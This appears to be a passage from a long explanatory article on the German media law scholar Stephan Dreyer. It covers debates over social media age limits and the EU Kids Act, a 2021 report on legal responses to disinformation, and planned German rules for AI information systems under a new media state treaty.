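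Lehmann shared his doubts about proportionality and feared that age-checking infrastructure could later be used to ask for other information, such as people's origin or real names. In April the European Commission (2026) still announced an age verification scheme, with criteria for providers and a public list of those that meet its privacy and security standards.

### The case for an age limit

Supporters of a ban point to what children already encounter on the platforms. Daniel Günther, the CDU premier of Schleswig-Holstein, cited violence, pornography, bullying and beauty ideals that can lead to eating disorders, according to osna.fm's *Schleswig‑Holstein Premier Urges Quick Ban on Social Media for Under‑16s*. His party wanted a clear age limit that reflects how young people develop, with compulsory age checks, according to osna.fm's *CDU Demands 16+ Social‑Media Ban for Children in Schleswig-Holstein*.

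The European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs* cited a figure of 25% of minors with "problematic" smartphone use. The Parliament wanted better design as well as an age limit. It called for a ban on recommender algorithms that aim to keep users engaged, which is close to what Dreyer wanted.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said the question was "whether and when social media can access our children", according to JURIST's *EU Commission announces age-based restrictions for minors across social media platforms* (2026). In a speech covered in Cork Safety Alerts' *EC President Proposes EU-Wide Social Media Age Limit and Age Verification App*, she cited Danish research that found that nearly half of what children see on social media is advertising. She also accused Meta of failing to enforce its own minimum age of 13.

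Isabel Brandhorst, who leads a research group on internet use disorders at Tübingen University Hospital, argued for a limit at the June 2025 briefing. She said that a quarter of primary school children already had an account on TikTok or Instagram, and that many parents allowed this against their own judgment because they did not want to isolate their child. She argued that a law would support these parents. She knew that some children would get round it, but thought that a law combined with a public campaign would keep most children off the platforms. Brandhorst liked Dreyer's idea of a basic account but doubted that companies would build one, because they could earn nothing from a service without advertising or long sessions.

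Dreyer used constitutional law to answer the argument about parents. Parents have duties as well as rights, and if they fail in those duties, the state may step in, but only in a way that helps them take up their duties again. He said a ban would do the opposite. Brandhorst, however, argued that a law would help parents do what they already think is right. Who is right depends on how families would react, and neither offered evidence about that.

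Dreyer responded to the doubt about companies' motives by saying that the DSA does not rely on goodwill. In February 2026 the European Commission accused TikTok of breaching the DSA and demanded changes to its algorithms and endless scrolling. He took this as proof that authorities can enforce the existing law. But the accusation came two years after the DSA took effect, and TikTok had yet to change anything in response, so supporters of a ban can fairly ask how long children should wait for protection.

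### From Australia to the EU Kids Act

The Australian law covers ten platforms, which face fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, according to Basic Tutorials, a German technology site. The site reports that many teenagers get round the law with VPNs or their parents' accounts, as Dreyer had expected. But a ban that some teenagers evade could still help those who stay away. Montag said in February 2026 that little was known except that platforms had closed accounts. He proposed comparing similar groups of young people over time in countries with and without a ban.

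On 2 March 2026 Dreyer and Thiel gave expert evidence at a hearing of the state parliament in Schleswig-Holstein, where Günther was campaigning for an age limit of 16. Other parties there later took less categorical positions. The Green position paper *Gefahren von Social Media eindämmen, Kompetenzen im Umgang stärken* (Grüne Landtagsfraktion Schleswig-Holstein, 2026), which refers to a hearing, weighs the platforms' unprecedented possibilities against harms such as hate and dependency. In *Zugang begrenzen, Systeme verändern und Kompetenzen stärken* (2026), a speech for the party of the Danish and Frisian minorities, Dirschauer proposed combining EU rules for platforms with restrictions for the youngest users and media education.

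The federal government had meanwhile sought advice from an expert commission that included Lampert of the HBI. On 24 June 2026 the commission offered an EU-wide ban for under-13s as one option and stricter duties for platforms as another, according to Köver (2026), in *Expert\*innen-Kommission schlägt Alternativen zum Social-Media-Verbot vor*. It also recommended banning phones at school up to and including year 7, as Walsroder Zeitung's *Expertenkommission empfiehlt Social-Media-Verbot ab 13 und Handyverbot bis Klasse 7* (2026) reported. The family minister, Karin Prien, chose a statutory minimum age of 13 for using one's own account independently, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Social Media* (2026). The commission presented its final report on 11 September, according to Deutscher Bildungsserver's *Kinder- und Jugendschutz in der digitalen Welt*.

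An EU panel reached a similar result on 13 July, recommending that children under 13 use social media only under supervision, according to ntv's *EU-Experten empfehlen Social-Media-Schranken bis 13 Jahre* (2026). It also favoured letting member states add restrictions for older teenagers, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Publication of the report from the European Commission's Special Panel*. Dreyer had warned against differing national rules, because providers would have to work out where each user is and apply that country's rules.

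The French parliament adopted a social media ban for under-15s in July, but the Constitutional Council struck it down. According to Inside Privacy, the Council held that the ban's restriction of freedom of expression was not appropriate, necessary or proportionate. It also found that the law lacked privacy safeguards for age checks. This is the strongest support Dreyer's argument has received so far, because a court applied much the same test and reached his conclusion. But the decision rests on French constitutional law and does not bind the EU.

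The European Commission proposed its own law, the EU Kids Act, on 17 September 2026. It would bar under-13s from social media, limit 13- and 14-year-olds to an hour a day and switch off AI chatbots for minors, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*. Scott (2026), in *Von der Leyen Moves to Lock Down Social Media for Under-15s*, quotes a leaked draft that called action at EU level "the most appropriate way forward". Dreyer had said for more than a year that the decision should be made at EU level.

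The proposal also avoids part of his objection on proportionality. In February he said he was thinking mainly of young people aged 13 or 14 and over, whom the Act would allow onto platforms. The one-hour daily limit resembles his suggestion that platforms limit excessive use, but it would apply to all 13- and 14-year-olds, however they spend their time online. His doubts about age checks remain, and the Irish Times' *Social media age limits* (2026) also described proof of age as a big obstacle to the plan.

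In December 2026 the Kids Act still needed the approval of the European Parliament and the member states, and Prien's age limit was still a plan. Von der Leyen had announced a second law, the Digital Fairness Act, for later in 2026. According to Telecompaper's *EU confirms plans for minimum age of 13 for social media*, the act would oblige platforms to design their services with safety and well-being in mind, which is closer to Dreyer's approach.

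### *Kein Kinderspiel*

Dreyer's book *Kein Kinderspiel* ("No child's play"), which Kohlhammer published in 2026, places the dispute in a wider account of what the law can do for children online. It describes how children use digital media and which legal instruments exist in Germany and Europe. According to Leibniz-HBI's *Kein Kinderspiel* (2026), it also identifies the law's limits, above all with global platforms, new business models, services that run on personal data, and technology that gets round older safeguards. Media education, parents and technical design therefore also have to help protect children.

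Dreyer does not see a shortage of legislation as the cause. In his 2026 article on AI systems for children, he wrote that recent years had brought a remarkable surge of regulation. He counted four important sets of rules (the AI Act, the DSA, the GDPR and the German states' treaty on the protection of minors) and found that together they still had a structural problem.

The law can make a platform turn off endless scrolling for a 13-year-old and block messages from strangers. But if a classmate humiliates her in a group chat, she needs an adult she trusts enough to tell, which the law cannot provide.

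## Disinformation, AI information systems and the new media treaty, 2021 to 2026

Many false or misleading statements are legal in Germany. *Disinformation* examines the risks of such statements and what the state may do about them. Dreyer wrote the report with Elena Stanciu, Keno Christopher Potthast and Wolfgang Schulz for the media authority of North Rhine-Westphalia. It was launched on 9 November 2021, according to the Hans-Bredow-Institut's *expert opinion on measures against disinformation published* (2021).

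They found much of the public debate alarmist. Some people claimed that disinformation was destroying democracy or social cohesion and called for a strong state to stop it, although few studies had measured its effects.

### Why intent and untruth are poor legal tests

Communication scholars usually define disinformation as untrue information that someone spreads to deceive. They call it misinformation if the person is mistaken. Dreyer and his co-authors thought this distinction useful for research but of little help to a court or authority deciding whether to delete a post or punish someone.

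Suppose someone invents a story that a town's tap water is poisoned. One person shares it because she believes it, another because he finds it funny, a third to earn advertising money, and a fourth to show which political side they are on. None of the four need intend to deceive anyone. Under a law based on intent, a court would have to examine each person separately, and could forbid one post while allowing an identical one. It would often have to consider people's other statements and political views to find out what they meant. Dreyer and his co-authors warned that the law would then start to punish attitudes.

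Untruth is also a hard criterion to apply. German law first asks whether a statement is a factual claim, which evidence can support or refute, or an opinion, which is neither true nor false. Many statements mix fact and opinion. If separating the two would distort the meaning, the Federal Constitutional Court treats the whole statement as an opinion and protects it. People can also mislead without saying anything untrue, for instance by quoting someone accurately but out of context.

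The European Convention on Human Rights protects factual claims that the speaker knows to be false, but allows stricter limits on them than on other speech. The German constitution does not protect such claims, but that alone would not make a general ban on lying constitutional. The state would still have to show a concrete danger to someone's rights, and it may not prescribe what is true.

Dreyer and colleagues looked at the possible harm to recipients instead of the speaker's motives. Their working definition covers statements that people have good reason to doubt, that are easy to spread, that an objective recipient would take to be presented as true, and that impair legally protected rights.

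If a website made to look like a local newspaper reported two days before an election that a candidate had withdrawn, the report would meet all four conditions, whatever the operator knew or intended. An accurate first report of a scandal could also meet them if the politician denied it convincingly and their reputation suffered. The definition is useful for identifying risks, which is how the study used it, but it would be far too broad as a ban.

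### What is at risk, and how much anyone knows

The report distinguishes risks to the rights of individuals, to rights that go beyond the individual, and to the legal interests and principles of society as a whole. This resembles the division between individuals, groups and society in the 2018 study of automated decisions. In each class, the harm may be direct, as when a false accusation damages a person's reputation, or indirect, as when a false rumour leads other people to attack someone.

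For individuals, the case for state intervention depends largely on how specific the affected right is. Personal autonomy is very broad, and the Federal Constitutional Court has held that the law cannot shield people from everything that might hinder their free development, because everyone lives under the influence of others. To justify intervention on this ground, the state would need evidence that disinformation affects how people form opinions. Dreyer and his co-authors found no indication that it changes opinions, though it may reinforce existing ones.

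The freedom to form a political will is narrower, so they thought less influence might be enough to justify a rule. The argument is strongest just before an election, when nobody has time to correct a false report. Even then, they expected disinformation to have enough influence only rarely, since voters' preferences are fairly stable. They cited an American study in which undecided voters were less likely than decided ones to believe ideological disinformation.

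These findings do not show that disinformation is harmless, because researchers find it hard to separate the effect of one message from everything else a person reads and hears. They know least about long-term effects, yet many campaigns aim at slow changes, such as a loss of trust in democratic institutions. The report also covers literature only up to May 2021, before chatbots became a common source of information.

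In his doctoral thesis, Dreyer accepts that a legislature may act before it has proof. According to the 2021 report, however, a restriction on speech is particularly hard to justify when the risk is abstract.

### Remedies that leave the truth open

German law already applies to some harmful falsehoods, especially those that damage a person's honour or violate personality rights. Misleading statements are much harder to act against when they accuse nobody, mix facts with opinions, or spread through people who believe them.

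Dreyer and his co-authors preferred remedies that work through procedures and independent bodies, so that no state authority has to rule on the content. People trust a site more if it deliberately imitates journalism, and the law can hold such a site to the duties of care that apply to journalists. An authority would then ask whether the site checked its claims properly. The law can also address the systematic use of automated accounts to make a dubious statement look popular, without judging the statement itself.

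Neither approach would do much to stop the neighbour who forwards the story about tap water. The report also considers education, official announcements and better information for regulators. It treats objectively disprovable claims separately from the rest.

A gentler remedy would be to tell people where a statement comes from and let them judge it. Dreyer studies the "scope and limitations" of such transparency duties, according to the Leibniz Institute for Media Research. In 2018 he and Schulz already doubted that people make good use of the information they receive.

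The disinformation report suggests why this is especially difficult in the media. Posts on social networks look much alike whatever their source, so users assess the source less critically. They also tend to give more weight to what friends and acquaintances tell them. When established media report a rumour and explain that it is false, people may still remember the rumour. Someone who shares a post to show loyalty to a group may not care who wrote it.

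### Epistemic trust and the SETA project

In 2026 Dreyer and Judith Möller, a scientific director of the HBI, began to study how disinformation affects teenagers. They are the contacts for SETA, a project with the Weizenbaum Institute that runs until 2029. The German Research Foundation (DFG) funds it as part of a programme on disinformation.

The project is about epistemic trust, which means relying on other people's knowledge for good reasons while recognising dubious claims. The Hans-Bredow-Institut's *Safeguarding Epistemic Trust in Adolescents* uses medicine as an example. Nobody can personally verify that every drug works, so people have to trust those who tested it.

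According to the institute, studies show that trusting too readily and distrusting everything both make adolescents more susceptible to conspiracy theories, so more trust is not always better.

SETA studies 13- to 17-year-olds. The institute says that adolescents' epistemic trust is unstable. It also says that many young people distrust traditional media and get their news mainly from social media, where they often come across false or dubious information. This explains the interest in adolescents but not the exact age limits.

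There is also a legal reason to look at minors separately. The German law on protecting them from harmful media covers fear, trauma and "socio-ethical disorientation", but not damage to their ability to judge what they can believe. SETA will examine whether the state's constitutional duty to protect minors' development extends to epistemic trust, drawing on the German constitution, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child.

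Such a duty could easily conflict with freedom of expression and information. Suppose a law made platforms hide unreliable news from everyone under 18. Somebody would have to decide which news is unreliable, and a government could use that power against its critics. Teenagers, who also have a right to inform themselves, would lose access to information. Publishers would lose readers because of a judgment they might dispute, and adults might have to prove their age to see the hidden articles. Lessons on how to check a source would not restrict anyone's speech, but they would reach only those who attend and pay attention.

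The researchers plan to ask adolescents in focus groups how they gain and lose trust in sources. They will then assess the benefits of possible measures, their effects on the rights of minors and others, and the danger of abuse. Focus groups can reveal reasons that a survey would miss, but they cannot show how common those reasons are or whether a measure would work.

### Bringing AI into the media treaty

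The German states are also planning media rules for AI services that give people information. Their draft Digital Media State Treaty calls these services AI information systems (KI-Informationssysteme).

Part 1 of the treaty mainly adapts German law to EU rules, especially the European Media Freedom Act. It also deals with who enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that concern the media. The office of Rhineland-Palatinate's premier reported that experts consulted in summer 2025 had broadly welcomed the proposed division of responsibilities (Staatskanzlei Rheinland-Pfalz, 2025).

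Part 2 contains the states' own ideas for new rules. Meese (2025), in *Broadcasting Commission publishes key points for new state digital media treaty*, summarised the plans that the states' joint Broadcasting Commission adopted on 22 October 2025. The plans described aims and possible measures but did not yet propose legal wording. A draft followed in 2026, and by September taz's *Staatsvertrag zu KI-Plattformen* (2026) had reported that the states wanted to regulate providers of AI-based information systems.

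The 2025 key points concerned AI services that present themselves as relevant to the media and to public opinion. These would presumably include a chatbot that summarises the day's news but not a program that only translates private letters. General-purpose chatbots do both, so it is hard to say where the rules should start to apply.

The states considered clearer rules on transparency and liability for these services, mandatory source references and links, and checks of whether answers are plausible against reliable sources. They wanted to protect the basis of communication in a free and democratic society. The Rundfunkkommission's decision, *Eckpunkte Digitale Medien-Staatsvertrag (DMStV)* (2025), cites independence, distance from the state and diversity as the principles of German media law. The states listed the AI measures under strengthening and financing journalism, so they also had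 an economic reason.

### Source links, worked through

A duty to link to sources would therefore have to help both readers and publishers. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord may raise the rent, and it says yes and links to two newspaper articles.

The links help her only if she opens them and compares them with the answer. Otherwise, they may make a wrong answer look better founded. Even with accurate links, the answer could misinform her if it repeated both articles correctly but omitted an exception that applies to her flat.

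The newspapers benefit if a reader visits their sites, where they can show her advertising or sell her a subscription, but a good summary gives her little reason to visit. A duty to provide links therefore cannot ensure that journalism earns money from AI answers. Copyright might do more, but it is one of the subjects the states said they could not settle alone.

A plausibility check would require the provider to compare the answer with reliable sources, so it would not depend on the tenant's diligence. But someone must decide which sources are reliable. If an authority chose them, it would come close to defining truth officially, which the 2021 report rejected. If the provider chose them, a private company would gain influence over which newspapers reach the public. A recognised self-regulation body could choose the sources under public supervision, as in the protection of minors, but it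 would need criteria that do not simply favour large, established publishers.

The rules might also be difficult to enforce abroad. The states acknowledged that the country-of-origin principle causes problems that need a federal or EU solution. If the principle applies to an AI provider based in Dublin, German rules on source links could face the same obstacle as a German social media ban.

Industry associations supported reform in general terms. A week after the consultation closed, the digital industry association Bitkom (2026) said that adapting the treaty to the digital media world was overdue. In May the *Stellungnahme zu den Eckpunkten des Digitale Medien-Staatsvertrags (Teil 2)* (2026) from the BVDW, another digital industry association, had described the key points as an important impetus for adapting media law to a world shaped by AI. VAUNET, the association of private media companies,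 also welcomed the plans, which could benefit its members because the states were considering looser advertising rules.

### A smaller role for the KJM

Part 2 would also transfer decisions about the protection of minors from the KJM to the heads of the state media authorities. The KJM would become an advisory body, according to Menschen Machen Medien's *Medienaufsicht regelt* (2026), an article in a trade union's media magazine. The magazine called this the largest reform of media supervision in a long time and reported criticism of it. The states wanted supervision to become more efficient and effective.

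By the criteria in Dreyer's thesis, courts have more reason to defer to a panel of experts that makes its own decisions than to an official who may listen to experts and then disagree with them. Courts might therefore examine decisions under the new system more closely. Dreyer also has a practical interest in the change because he holds posts at self-regulation bodies that the KJM supervises.

### The November 2026 opinion

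The consultation on part 2 closed on 13 November 2026. Schulz, Dreyer, Jasmin Hamid Habib, Matthias C. Kettemann and Tobias Mast submitted a joint opinion (Hans-Bredow-Institut, 2026). It covers the planned changes to both the general media treaty and the treaty on the protection of minors.

Several of them had worked together on such opinions before. Schulz and Dreyer (2018) commented on the draft of the present media treaty, including its rules for intermediaries such as search engines, in *Stellungnahme zum Diskussionsentwurf eines Medienstaatsvertrags der Länder*. Hölig, Hasebrink, Dreyer and Schulz (2019) responded to the second draft in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum zweiten Diskussionsentwurf eines Medienstaatsvertrags der Länder vom Juli 2019*. Kettemann, one of the legal experts who assisted with the disinformation report, then commented on a federal bill with Mast, Schulz and Dreyer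 in *Zum DDG-Referentenentwurf des BMDV vom 1. August 2023* (Mast, Kettemann and colleagues, 2023).

The Hans-Bredow-Institut (2026) reports that, in their 2026 opinion, the five welcome many of the draft's aims but see considerable challenges in its detailed provisions, including those on AI information systems. It also reports that the German UNESCO Commission's committee on communication and information discussed the same subject in Hamburg on 19 November.

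Schulz, who chaired the committee, said there that anyone who wants to regulate AI information systems must know how they work and how people use them. He warned that lawmakers otherwise produce rules that fail to achieve their aim. For source links, that would mean knowing how often people open them and whether doing so changes what they believe. The states' key points include more monitoring to recognise future risks early. This could supply some of that knowledge if it covers users as well as companies.
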